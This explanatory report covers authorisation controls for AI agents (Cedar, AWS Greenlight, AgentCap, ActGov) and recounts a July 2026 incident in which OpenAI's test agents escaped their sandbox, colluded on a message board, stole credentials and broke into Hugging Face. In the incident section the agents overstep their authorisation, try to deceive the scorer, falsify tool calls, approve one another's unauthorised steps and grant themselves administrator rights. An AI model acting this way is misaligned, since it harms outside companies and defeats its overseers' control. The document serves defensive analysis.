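Another safeguard ties the agent's credential to the exact setup that was approved. A program outside the agent's control computes a digest, a short string of characters that changes if any part of the setup changes. The setup might include the model's version, the standing instructions, the list of tools, the settings file and the version of the authorisation policy. The credential service issues a short-lived credential only if the digest matches the approved value.

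Suppose the agent receives a 15-minute credential at 10:00 and changes its settings file at 10:02. When it asks for a new credential at 10:15, the digest no longer matches, and the service refuses until a person has approved the new setup. The agent could still use the old credential for the 13 minutes in between. To remove that gap, the enforcement point would have to check the current digest on every request, so that an agent would lose access as soon as it changed its own settings.

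*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) bases an agent's authority on evidence, such as test results, that the agent works safely under certain conditions. If a change to the agent's model, prompt, tools or memory affects this evidence, the authority does not automatically carry over. The system also reacts to outside events. In one example, it authorises a trading agent's order under version 41 of the agent's authority, and the order waits in a queue. New evidence then lowers the agent's trading limit and creates version 42. The enforcement point rejects the waiting order because it carries the old version number, although nobody has edited the policy.

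Shajari tested the design with a set of scenarios in one simulated trading system he built for the purpose, where it rejected outdated orders before they reached the simulated broker. The tests show that the mechanism can work in that software, but not how it would perform at a company with hundreds of agents and constant updates.

Updates are the main practical problem with requiring approval after any change. If a company runs 30 agents and each changes its configuration five times a day, people would have to approve 150 configurations daily, and would soon approve them without looking. Shajari's design reduces this work because only the evidence that a change might affect has to be re-examined. But somebody must correctly list what each piece of evidence depends on, and if they miss a dependency, the agent keeps authority it should have lost.

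The digest also can't detect changes to anything it leaves out. If it omits the policy version, an agent could rewrite the company's policy without changing its own configuration. An agent that reads a malicious email can start following an attacker's instructions without any change to its model, tools or settings. The text it reads changes with every step, so including that text in the digest would force a new approval after every tool call. Configuration-bound credentials therefore help most against lasting changes to an agent and very little against prompt injection.

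### Agents as policy maintainers

Keeping agents away from the policy has a drawback, because they could be good at maintaining it. A large company may have tens of thousands of rules, many written for projects that have ended or employees who have left. People rarely have time to review them all, so unused rights accumulate. An agent can compare each identity's rights with a year of logs and find those that were never used. If a ban on agents means that nobody does this work, the company may be less secure.

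Vendors already sell agents for this purpose. Help Net Security's *Veza expands platform with AI Access Agents for enterprise identity governance* (2026) describes three that the identity company Veza offered in early access in February. One answers questions about access risks, one searches for who has access to what, and one helps reviewers focus on the riskiest permissions. Veza claims that the third eliminates reviewer fatigue, but accepting all of its recommendations may be as careless as approving every request.

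An agent needs only read access to the policy to answer questions, search and prepare reviews. A company can get most of the benefit by letting the agent propose changes without applying them. The agent writes the proposed change and its reasons, a person with a separate identity reviews it, and a deployment service applies exactly the approved text. The service should itself calculate how the change affects everyone's rights, because the agent's summary could be wrong or repeat something an attacker planted.

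Vuppala recommends a similar arrangement for ordinary access requests. In his example, an employee called Emily asks an assistant for permission to view a dashboard. After Emily confirms, the workflow records the agent, Emily's account, the dashboard, and permission to submit one request for viewing access. A request for a different dashboard or a higher level of access needs a new confirmation. The agent never receives permission to grant access, so even a very persuasive tester could only get it to file a request.

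Propose-only access is slower, and companies may be tempted to drop the review once the agent has made a few hundred good proposals. But a good record on routine proposals is weak evidence of what an agent will do when a restriction blocks its task. Few proposals increase the agent's own rights, so keeping a human review for those would take little time.

A less restrictive rule lets an agent change its own rights, but only to reduce them. After updating a database, for example, an agent could give up its write access before reading emails from strangers. An attacker who had planted an instruction in one of those emails would then have less authority to misuse. The rule fits a common principle for delegation. In well-designed systems, according to Surapani and colleagues, authority only shrinks as it passes from a person to an agent and then to other agents.

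The service cannot enforce this rule by simply allowing deletions and refusing additions. Deleting a line from a policy can increase an agent's rights if the line was a denial, and leaving a group can do the same if the group had restrictions. The service has to compare the agent's effective rights before and after the change, and accept it only if

rights after ⊆ rights before

The symbol ⊆ means that every right in the first set is also in the second. The comparison should use reachable rights, because a change could leave the agent's current rights the same and still give it a way to gain new ones. The service should also refuse any change that affects another identity. For example, removing an administrator's access adds nothing to the agent's rights, but it could prevent the administrator from stopping the agent.

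An agent also must not be able to restore access it has given up, since that would require permission to grant access. This can leave a job half finished. If the agent gives up write access at 14:00 and discovers at 14:05 that its last update was wrong, it has to ask a person to restore the access or repair the data. A person who receives many such requests may give the agent a broad permanent role, so it is better to issue a new short-lived credential for each task and let the agent reduce only that credential's permissions.

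## Authorisation checked outside the model: Cedar, AWS Greenlight and research systems

To accept only changes that reduce an agent's rights, a service has to work out what each version of a policy allows. It can do this if the policy consists of precise rules that a program can evaluate. Such a program, called a policy engine, compares each request with the rules and returns "allow" or "deny". The model that proposed the tool call takes no part in the decision.

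Cedar is an open language for writing these rules. AWS developed it and, according to InfoQ (2026), contributed it in late 2025 to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which hosts open-source projects. In March 2026 AWS made a Cedar-based check generally available to companies that run agents on AgentCore, its agent platform. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) explains that a gateway intercepts each tool call an agent makes and checks it against the rules before the tool receives it.

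### How Cedar decides a tool call

A Cedar request has four parts. The principal is the identity making the request, the action is the operation, the resource is what the operation would affect, and the context holds other relevant facts, such as whether the company has frozen changes. Cedar denies a request unless a `permit` rule matches it, and a matching `forbid` rule overrides every `permit`.

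Suppose a company wants an agent called repair-agent to restart production services but never delete them. It could write two rules:

```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"repair-agent",
  action == Action::"restart",
  resource is Service
)
when { resource.environment == "production" }
unless { context.changeFreeze };

forbid (
  principal is Agent,
  action == Action::"delete",
  resource is Service
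)
when { resource.environment == "production" };
```

The agent first asks to restart a service called billing-api, and later asks to delete it.

| | First request | Second request |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | repair-agent | repair-agent |
| Action | restart | delete |
| Resource | billing-api, labelled "production" | billing-api, labelled "production" |
| Context | no change freeze | no change freeze |
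| Does the `permit` match? | Yes | No, it covers only restarts |
| Does the `forbid` match? | No | Yes |
| Decision | Allow | Deny |

Cedar would refuse the second request even without the `forbid` rule, because no `permit` covers deletion. The `forbid` matters if a colleague later adds a rule that lets repair-agent do anything.

The four parts must come from sources the agent doesn't control. The gateway can take the principal from the agent's credential and the label from the company's inventory of services. If the agent supplied the label, it could get a deletion approved by describing a production service as a test copy. The gateway also checks only the calls that pass through it. An agent that finds a token the cloud provider accepts directly, as the one at PocketOS did, can bypass the gateway.

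### Searching for a request that breaks a rule

Testing requests one by one can reveal a mistake in a policy but rarely proves that there is none. With 40 agents, 25 actions, 2,000 services and a change freeze that is either on or off, a computer could still test all 4 million possible requests. But once a rule depends on a file path or an amount of money, the number of possible requests has no practical limit.

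Automated reasoning avoids this by treating the policy as a logical formula. For a request *q*,

allow(*q*) = (some `permit` matches *q*) ∧ ¬(some `forbid` matches *q*)

where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". The company then states a property that should always hold, such as "no agent can delete a production service". A program called a solver looks for a request that breaks it, which means one that makes all of these true:

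agent(*q*) ∧ delete(*q*) ∧ production(*q*) ∧ allow(*q*)

No such request exists under the two rules above. The only `permit` requires the action to be a restart, and no action is both a restart and a deletion. The solver finds the formula unsatisfiable, which proves the property for every possible request.

Now suppose an engineer adds a `permit` that lets everyone in the maintainers group delete services, and narrows the `forbid` to name only repair-agent. The solver finds a counterexample in which cleanup-agent, a member of maintainers, deletes billing-api. The engineer can see from this one request what is wrong with the rules.

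SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solvers handle numbers, text and sets as well as true and false. AWS has used one for years in Zelkova, the engine behind a tool that shows customers who can reach their cloud resources. A tool called Cedar Analysis finds logical errors, conflicts and redundant rules in Cedar policies, according to AWS News' *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* (2026). For example, a `permit` that some `forbid` always overrides can never take effect, which its author probably didn't expect.

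Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman's proof does not rule out this method, because it concerns rights gained through sequences of commands that change the rules. Here the rules stay fixed and the solver checks one request. A solver may still fail to reach an answer on a complicated formula. AWS notes that a sound system may return an undetermined result, which a careful company would treat as a failed check.

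### Comparing two versions of a policy

The same method can show what a change to the policy would add. The solver looks for a request that the new policy allows and the old one refuses:

new(*q*) ∧ ¬old(*q*)

Suppose the company decides that repair-agent may delete a production service if a person has approved it. An engineer adds a `permit` for deletions by repair-agent, and adds `unless { context.approved }` to the `forbid`. The solver finds that repair-agent can now delete billing-api when `approved` is true. The engineer expected this, so she excludes approved requests and runs the search again. The solver then finds that repair-agent can delete test-api, a staging service, without approval, because the new `permit` applies in every environment and the `forbid` covers only production.

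The company must also make sure that the agent cannot set `approved` itself.

Running the search in both directions classifies the whole change:

| Does the new policy allow something the old one refused? | Does it refuse something the old one allowed? | Effect of the change |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | None, the two policies are equivalent |
| Yes | No | Wider access |
| No | Yes | Narrower access |
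| Yes | Yes | Wider in some places, narrower in others |

A service that lets agents give up rights but never gain them could automatically accept a change with a "no" in the first column. *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) explains that the research system Progent already uses an SMT solver to tell whether an update narrows or expands the tool calls an agent may make.

Comparing rules cannot detect changes to the data they use, such as an agent joining the maintainers group, unless the company also compares the group list. The comparison also covers only immediate access, so the company has to calculate the agent's reachable rights separately.

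### AWS Greenlight

AWS now includes these checks in Greenlight, a service for companies that don't want to write formal rules themselves. AWS announced the service, which is available in preview, at its re:Invent conference on 1 December 2026 (Wheatley, 2026, *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control*).

According to Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026), an agent under Greenlight starts with no access to tools or network destinations, and the company's staff choose which connections to allow. A language model drafts rules from material the staff select, such as security standards, written procedures and records of earlier tool calls. Automated reasoning then flags conflicting rules and finds routes to resources outside the agent's approved access. Millward (2026), in *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent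 Governance*, adds that this check covers combinations of access that could allow an unintended action. Before accepting a rule change, staff can see which recorded calls it would have blocked.

Greenlight sends the approved rules to the AgentCore gateway or to Strands Box, an open-source sandbox for agents. Help Net Security's account doesn't name the language the rules are written in, but it may well be Cedar, since the gateway enforces Cedar policies. Strands Box uses Dogwood, a newer language from AWS. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, Dogwood builds on Cedar and uses the same authorisation model.

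Strands Box is a sandbox meant to stop an agent from bypassing the gateway. Help Net Security's *Strands Box* (2026) explains that shell commands, Python code, tool calls and network traffic pass through four checkpoints, each of which requests a decision from the policy engine. Marc Brooker, who wrote AWS's post on the design, says the aim is that "the policy layer is the only way out of the box". The agent receives only placeholders for the keys that a company configures, and the network checkpoint inserts the real key as the request leaves.

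This could have helped PocketOS, whose agent found a real token in a file. But if PocketOS had given the agent direct access to that file without configuring the token, the agent could still have read the token. The network checkpoint would then have been the last defence, and a rule that checked only the destination would have allowed the deletion if the agent normally needed to reach Railway.

Greenlight enforces its rules outside the agent, so the agent cannot rewrite them from inside its sandbox. UA.News' *Amazon's AWS cloud division launches Greenlight service to control AI agents*, which relays a Fortune report, adds that the agent cannot see them either. But the rules also need protection while people are writing them. Developers can start Greenlight from a coding agent such as Kiro or Claude Code by typing "govern my agent". If the developer's account can also approve and deploy rules,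 a coding agent running with the developer's permissions may be able to change the rules itself. A company can prevent this by reserving approval for a separate account.

Records of earlier calls carry a similar risk. Greenlight can propose rule updates based on an agent's recent activity, and if an agent has often exceeded its task, its records may make this look normal. If a language model drafts a `permit` from those records, the agent has influenced its own policy without opening it. Greenlight requires people to approve such updates, and showing them an example of the access each update would add might help them decide.

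### What a proof leaves out

AWS makes strong claims for Greenlight. ITWeb's *AWS creates gateway to 'trust' AI agents* reports that AWS chief executive Matt Garman said the logic proves there is "no chance of misinterpretation" and no way for an agent to break a specified rule. TechRadar's *'It's truly unlike anything else out there today'* (2026) quotes AWS's launch post as saying that agents "can be trusted with even high-stakes tasks". AWS vice-president Shawn Bice was more careful, saying the service could verify all combinations of an agent's actions "within a specified model", according to UA.News. A proof covers that model, but the real system may differ from it in several ways.

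If somebody has mislabelled billing-api as "staging", the `forbid` rule doesn't apply to it, although the proof that no agent can delete a service labelled "production" is still correct. A missing label can also disable the rule, because Cedar ignores any rule that produces an error, including a `forbid`. In the example, the deletion would still fail because no `permit` allows it, but it would succeed if a colleague added a broad `permit`.

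A company can also fail to write a rule it needs. The rules above don't cover detaching a service's database or reducing its servers to zero, either of which could stop the service as effectively as deleting it. Refusal by default protects the company as long as every `permit` names specific actions. Once a `permit` covers all actions, staff have to think of every dangerous one and forbid it.

Garman's claim of "no chance of misinterpretation" is hardest to defend when a language model translates ordinary sentences into rules. A company might tell Greenlight that agents must never delete customer data, and the drafted rule could protect the customer database but omit a folder of exported invoices. A solver can prove that the rule has no contradictions, but it cannot check whether the company meant to include the invoices. Showing staff which past calls the rule would have blocked helps them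 spot such errors, but only if someone has already tried to delete an invoice.

Cedar also checks each request separately, so, like an AWS session policy, it can allow a harmful series of calls. Suppose billing-api runs on 12 servers, each of which takes four minutes to restart. If repair-agent restarts all 12 within a minute, the service goes down even though the policy allowed every request. Dogwood can prevent this because its rules can refer to earlier actions. AWS's example limits an agent to three Slack messages in 10 minutes. If the agent tries to send a fourth, the refusal includes the rule so that the agent can respond by waiting. Brooker also suggests a daily spending cap and a rule that lets an agent publish code only after the tests have passed.

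Somebody still has to foresee the harmful series of actions and set a sensible limit. With no more than two restarts in any 10 minutes, the agent would need 50 minutes to start restarting the last pair of servers, which might be too slow in an emergency. The history can also be incomplete. Strands Box doesn't record reads and writes to files that the company has opened to the agent directly, so a rule that blocks network requests after the agent reads customer data would miss those reads.

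Finally, the program that enforces the rules may have bugs, which a proof about the rules does not rule out. Brooker acknowledges that Strands Box requires trusting more code, including complex interpreters, than some alternatives do, and that "bugs could mean bypassed policy".

Garman argued for Greenlight by saying that an agent that makes an error in 0.1% of its steps has about a 35% chance of completing 1,000 steps correctly. The figure is closer to 37% (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), assuming that errors are independent and that any one of them ruins the task. But many errors break no rule. An agent can restart the wrong server or book the wrong flight with permission. If rules blocked half of the errors and the agent recovered from every refusal, its chance of success would rise to about 61% (0.9995¹⁰⁰⁰). Dealing with the other half would still require testing, human review or a way to undo them.

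Automated reasoning is useful because it covers every scenario in the model at once. Wheatley's article also suggests that a rule shown to hold in one scenario will hold in all of them, but one successful scenario doesn't show this. The early users Help Net Security describes, including Delta Air Lines and the mortgage audit company LoanLogics, were still planning how to use the service, so their experience doesn't yet show how well its rules match what companies need.

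### Checking where a call's details came from

A rule that lets an agent pay bills may also allow a payment to a thief whose account number came from a planted email. To refuse that payment, the policy engine needs a record of where the account number came from.

*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes a Virginia Tech system of the same name that checks this origin. The system uses capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that each grant one specific permission. An agent holds no lasting authority, so it must declare a purpose for each tool call. A policy engine then checks seven conditions, including whether the policy permits that purpose and whether the agent has completed any required earlier step. If all seven hold, the engine signs a token for that action and resource, and a separate gateway checks the token before forwarding the call. In the sample banking policy,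 a token for sending money expires after 30 seconds and can be used only once.

The policy's author marks certain arguments, such as the recipient of a payment, as sensitive. AgentCap records which values came from the user's instructions or other trusted fields, and which came from free text such as emails. It refuses the call if a sensitive argument's value appears only in untrusted text. This check doesn't require the model to recognise the email as an attack, but it does depend on the policy author's labels. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao acknowledge that AgentCap cannot correct for a source wrongly marked as trusted.

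ActGov, from the Southern University of Science and Technology in China, also considers where arguments came from, but uses a solver to check the rules in advance. It describes each proposed call with a fixed set of records, such as whether the task allows this tool, whether the call sends data out, and whether an argument comes from an untrusted source. Each record has only a limited number of possible values. A language model drafts rules over these records from tool descriptions, examples of ordinary tasks and earlier failures. The Z3 solver then searches for a combination of records *r* and a decision *v* that follows the policy *P* but breaks a safety requirement *A*:

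∃ *r*, *v*: *P*(*r*, *v*) ∧ ¬*A*(*r*, *v*)

The symbol ∃ means "there exists". If Z3 finds a combination, the rules go back for revision. If it finds none for any requirement, administrators can approve the rules, and ActGov freezes them before the agent starts work.

The first group of rules limits the agent to the tools and resources that the user's task needs, the second applies to every task, such as a ban on outgoing actions based on planted text, and the third requires an extra step when a case is uncertain. When the agent runs, an ordinary program applies the rules and gives the same decision for the same records. But a language model fills in some of those records, because deciding whether an argument came from an untrusted source can require reading text. If the model marks a planted account number as the user's own, ActGov may allow the payment while following every rule. Zhang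 and colleagues reduce this risk by limiting the model to short, predefined answers, but Z3's proof does not cover those answers.

*Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes a simpler system, the Open Agent Passport, which is a signed document that lists what an agent may do and within what limits. Before every tool call, the software around the agent checks that the passport is active and covers the action, that a policy exists for that action, and that no rule in the policy forbids the call. The check doesn't use a language model. The sample passport allows payments of up to $5,000 each and $25,000 a day. The software can check the per-payment limit from the payment request alone, but the daily limit requires a running total, which another part of the system has to supply because the algorithm doesn't keep one. Uchibeke says the passport doesn't prevent harmful side effects of permitted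 actions.

### How the research systems performed

The people who built these three systems also tested them. Zhang and colleagues tested ActGov on AgentDojo and AgentDyn, two sets of agent tasks with planted instructions, using several models and kinds of attack. They report that it consistently made attacks less successful, preserved the agents' ability to do their tasks and outperformed existing defences.

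Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 on 949 attacked tasks from AgentDojo and 1,054 from a second set, InjecAgent. AgentCap reduced the attack success rate for both models on both sets, to zero for GPT-5.4. They ran each condition only once, so the results don't show how much the rates would vary between runs. Even if the attacks were a random sample, zero successes in about 1,000 attempts would be consistent with a true rate of up to roughly 0.3%. Newer models often resist planted instructions better without any outside check, so AgentCap may be only partly responsible for the zero rate.

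Uchibeke tested the passport against human attackers, which makes his evaluation the most realistic of the three. He offered a $5,000 bounty and recorded 4,437 authorisation decisions over 1,151 sessions. Attackers persuaded the model 74.6% of the time under a permissive policy, while none of 879 attempts succeeded under a restrictive one. The comparison is weak evidence about the passport itself because both conditions had a policy and differed only in how much it allowed. It does show that a strict rule can hold when the model has been fooled. Uchibeke describes the two groups of attackers as comparable but doesn't say he assigned them at random. He works for APort Technologies, the company behind the system.

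These attacks came from outsiders, so the results don't measure how well the systems prevent overreach by the agent itself. In the invented web shop, an agent short of disk space deleted last month's staging backups. AgentCap's check on the origin of arguments would not have stopped the deletion if the volume numbers came from a trusted list of disks. ActGov's limits on each task might have stopped it, but only if they distinguished unused volumes from backups.

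### Refused work and delay

A policy that refuses every request stops every attack, so the number of attacks a system stops means little unless we also know how much legitimate work it refuses. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap in controlled scenarios, and every legitimate operation they tried succeeded. They also built an analyser that looks for contradictions in a policy before anyone uses it. It found a permission in their banking policy that no agent could have obtained, an error that would have blocked legitimate work every time.

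Even a policy without contradictions can refuse a reasonable request. For example, a user may ask an agent to pay a plumber's invoice when the account number appears only in the plumber's email. AgentCap's rule blocks the payment because the number comes only from untrusted text. The user then has to type in the number, or the policy's author has to trust some part of the email, which an attacker could exploit.

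AgentCap's trust score can make one refusal more disruptive. Each agent starts at 0.8 by default, and every refusal or abnormal result multiplies its score by 0.7. Three in a row reduce a new agent's score to 0.274, below the 0.3 threshold at which AgentCap revokes all the agent's permissions and isolates it. The sample policy requires a score of at least 0.8 to send money. A single refusal lowers a new agent's score to 0.56, and since each normal result closes only 1% of the gap to 1, the agent needs 79 normal results before it can send money again. An attacker could therefore disable an honest agent by planting instructions that AgentCap is certain to refuse.

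Delay seems to be a smaller problem. Uchibeke measured a median of 53 milliseconds per decision over 1,000 trials. At that rate, an agent making 1,000 calls would wait about 53 seconds in total, which is little if each model step takes several seconds. He also cites ceLLMate, a sandbox for agents that use a web browser, which made tasks take 7% to 15% longer. ActGov runs the Z3 solver before deployment, so solving adds no delay while the agent works, though asking a language model to fill in records presumably adds some.

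A company can measure how much legitimate work a policy would refuse before enforcing it. AWS lets customers run a Dogwood policy in a mode that only logs what it would have decided. If the policy would have refused 40 of last week's 2,000 calls, staff can read those 40 in the log and count how many were legitimate. The policy blocks nothing in this mode, so the company still needs its other safeguards.

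If the authorisation service fails completely, the Open Agent Passport refuses every call by default. This is safe for a deletion but could leave a repair half finished. Operators can configure it to allow calls during such a failure, and the audit log records that they have done so.

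## Research agents reach another company's servers: OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026

OpenAI also used controls outside the model to restrict its research agents. When it measured how well its models could attack software, it ran each agent in a sandbox with no direct internet access, behind network controls that the agent was not supposed to be able to change. In July 2026, without being told to, agents in one of these tests reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

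Three first-hand accounts describe the incident. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew whose agents were responsible. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. The same day, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which reports what they found in six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report.

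### What OpenAI asked the agents to do

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent gets a target program with a known vulnerability and must use that vulnerability to retrieve a "flag", a secret string that proves the attack worked. According to Wijk and colleagues, the instructions made clear that no other way of getting the flag would count.

The agents had a command line and could install software packages from Artifactory, a package store made by JFrog. OpenAI ran Artifactory inside its research network so that sandboxes would not have to contact public sites. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber requests to measure the models' full ability. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI sells.

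OpenAI meant the agents to work alone, but they could write to Artifactory and used it as a message board. Until early July, many research jobs shared one Artifactory credential, which was all the agents needed to leave notes for one another. OpenAI then removed the credential and rebuilt the service, which also erased the notes. But the rebuilt Artifactory still accepted some writes without a credential, and a new message board appeared on 8 July. Fail-safe defaults are meant to prevent this kind of access.

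### Timeline

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes cyber tests after rebuilding Artifactory |
| 8 July | Agents reach the public internet and start a new message board |
| 9 July | Agents run code in a sandbox that a customer of the cloud provider Modal had set up |
| 10 July | An agent finds 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and shares them |
| 11 July | Agents extract data from a Hugging Face production server, then run commands on one |
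| 12 July | Agents gain administrator access to parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion, which it has reported to law enforcement |
| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's own network leads it to start shutting down the test |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face |
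| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part publicly |

Some accounts date the start of the incident to 8 July, when the agents got out of OpenAI's test environment, and others to 11 July, when they entered Hugging Face's production systems. According to the blogger Dubach, Hugging Face's later timeline begins at 02:28 UTC on 9 July, with the first action the company could recover. The attack on the production systems lasted from 11 to 13 July, after three days of preparation.

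The companies' reconstructions give different times for when full control of an outside sandbox began. Hugging Face puts the first command with such control at 04:01 on 9 July, while OpenAI first confirms it at 11:34. The companies may be describing different commands.

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself. Its monitoring uses a language model to sort security signals, and a combination of these signals revealed the attack. The company then used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, which it says took hours instead of days. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender studying an attack from an attacker. It then switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own computers.

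OpenAI took longer to find out. On 17 July, it asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity in its research network, where agents were still active. Investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials. OpenAI might have taken even longer if its agents had not also attacked OpenAI, although Hugging Face's investigation had by then found the name of an OpenAI server.

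### The scale of the attack

The agents used publicly exposed credentials and previously unknown software flaws to run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers (servers that process datasets) and gain administrator access to several groups of machines. Getting from the first worker to administrator access took them less than 13 hours. They also downloaded four private code repositories. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the roughly 17,600 actions in Hugging Face's timeline failed.

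The damage to customers seems to have been small. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appear to relate to the test. Hugging Face found no tampering with public models or datasets.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on the test. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 of them used the message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, no more than 3.5% of the agents attacked Hugging Face. But of 533 agents already using the message board when the attack began, over 90% joined in. The message board therefore did much to spread the attack, since every agent on it could use the 14 credentials that one agent had found.

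The attack began to slow before either company had stopped it. At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents stopped running at the same moment, including all 11 that Wijk and colleagues identified as the most important coordinators. The investigators don't know why, but they suspect an outside process killed the agents, so the attack might have gone further otherwise.

### Permission from other agents

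In the reasoning they wrote out before acting, the agents often stated that the attack was outside the task. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." This is a clear case of overreach, since the agent had correctly identified the limit of its authorisation. Wijk and colleagues found that such doubts rarely changed what the agents did. One agent refused to take part. Another decided not to use a key that could have deleted Hugging Face's servers, but kept using other stolen credentials.

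Some agents asked for permission on the message board. They developed commands in which HOLD meant wait, GO meant proceed and VETO meant stop. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that paused because it recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised. Another agent replied with GO and a six-minute deadline. In another case, an agent announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when none did.

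None of the agents had authority over Hugging Face's servers, so none could grant second-person approval, although this resembles it. Late in the attack, some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically after others had posted under the wrong names. A signature could show which agent had written GO, but not whether that agent had the right to approve the action. An enforcement point that accepts approvals has to check both the approver's identity and its authority.

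Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to help read the logs, and it made a similar mistake. When it reviewed an agent that had submitted a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository, it suggested the behaviour might be less concerning because the other agents had approved it.

### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer (the program that would mark their tasks) worked, rather than to steal the answers.

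Within hours of starting the message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flags without attacking the target programs. But they had read the ExploitGym paper, which says that a correct solution must also use the intended vulnerability. They expected the scorer to read their logs and fail anyone who had cheated, so they looked for ways to deceive it. They hoped that earlier test runs stored at Hugging Face would show how the scorer worked.

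OpenAI's version of the scorer did not include this check. The agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had, and the attack did not improve their scores.

To study the agents' motives, the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, on the morning of 11 July. An agent could have several motives.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
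|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever was available | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping the other agents | 21 |

When limited to one main motive per agent, the model labeled it as the scorer for about 60% of agents and as solutions or other agents' runs for about 30%. In its post, OpenAI puts more emphasis on looking up solutions online, which it names as a primary driver. But it also reports that many agents kept attacking Hugging Face days after they had found the correct flag, which fits the investigators' explanation better.

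The 60% figure is uncertain. It comes from a single hour, so it may not describe the agents that began the attack or those that joined later. The two main motives overlap, because a record of an earlier run could both contain a solution and show how the scorer treated it. The investigators did not have time to check the labels carefully, and they found other errors in the model's analysis. They also could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol, which powered some of the attackers, gave a misleading account.

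Wijk and colleagues estimate that their records cover a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. In at least 96 of about 1,300 logs, an agent had falsified tool calls, so the log showed one command while the agent ran another. All the falsified calls they found were small tests, but better forgeries would be harder to find.

Even a complete log would show only what the model wrote about its reasons, which may differ from what caused its behaviour. Reasoning written before an action is still better evidence than a later explanation such as the "confession" at PocketOS. The finding about the scorer is also plausible because it appeared in the agents' messages and projects as well as in their private reasoning. The scorer was probably a major motive, but the exact percentages deserve little weight.

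Intent also matters for legal responsibility. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, as saying "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. Schneier asks why nobody is charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and compares the incident to the Morris Worm, an experimental program that spread across the early internet in 1988. Robert Morris, who wrote the worm, was convicted although he had not meant to cause damage. But he had deliberately released a program designed to enter other people's computers, while OpenAI had tried to keep its agents contained. It seems easier to argue that OpenAI was careless than that it intended the access.

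### The warning signs

The Axios article *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the technical report that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI says that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. People at the company noticed signs of trouble on at least three occasions.

| Date | What staff saw | What followed | Time before agents entered Hugging Face |
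|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | The leaders handling the July outage did not know how significant this was | About 6 weeks |
| 27 June | An alert about scanning inside the research network, which responders traced to ExploitGym and the message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop | 14 days |
| 5 July | An Artifactory outage, with an unauthorised account and other signs of a takeover | OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed testing two days later | 6 days |

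ExploitGym asks agents to attack software, so an alert about an agent scanning a network could look like normal test activity, which helps explain the decision on 27 June. But the responders had also found the message board. Agents that were supposed to be isolated were using it to communicate, so the isolation had failed, whatever they were discussing.

On 5 July, responders treated the problem as a compromised server and repaired the server. The agents still tended to look for ways around their restrictions, and they still had tasks that encouraged this. Agents reached the internet again at 00:06 on 8 July, the day after testing resumed.

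OpenAI's investigation also found earlier cases. On 13 May, an agent in a training run used a publicly exposed Hugging Face credential to search for a missing file. OpenAI doesn't say that anyone noticed this at the time.

### Agents that made themselves administrators

The agents repeatedly changed access permissions in OpenAI's own network. On 26 June they gained administrator rights over Artifactory and created administrator accounts for themselves. On 13 July they stole the key that Artifactory used to sign its access tokens, which let them issue valid administrator tokens. Six days later, agents running on a different internal model found material from this theft in a readable part of Artifactory and used it to regain control.

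On 19 July, agents also gained administrator rights over a group of machines in the research network. They read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. They then changed the network in a way that could have exposed part of it to internet traffic. During the cleanup, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created.

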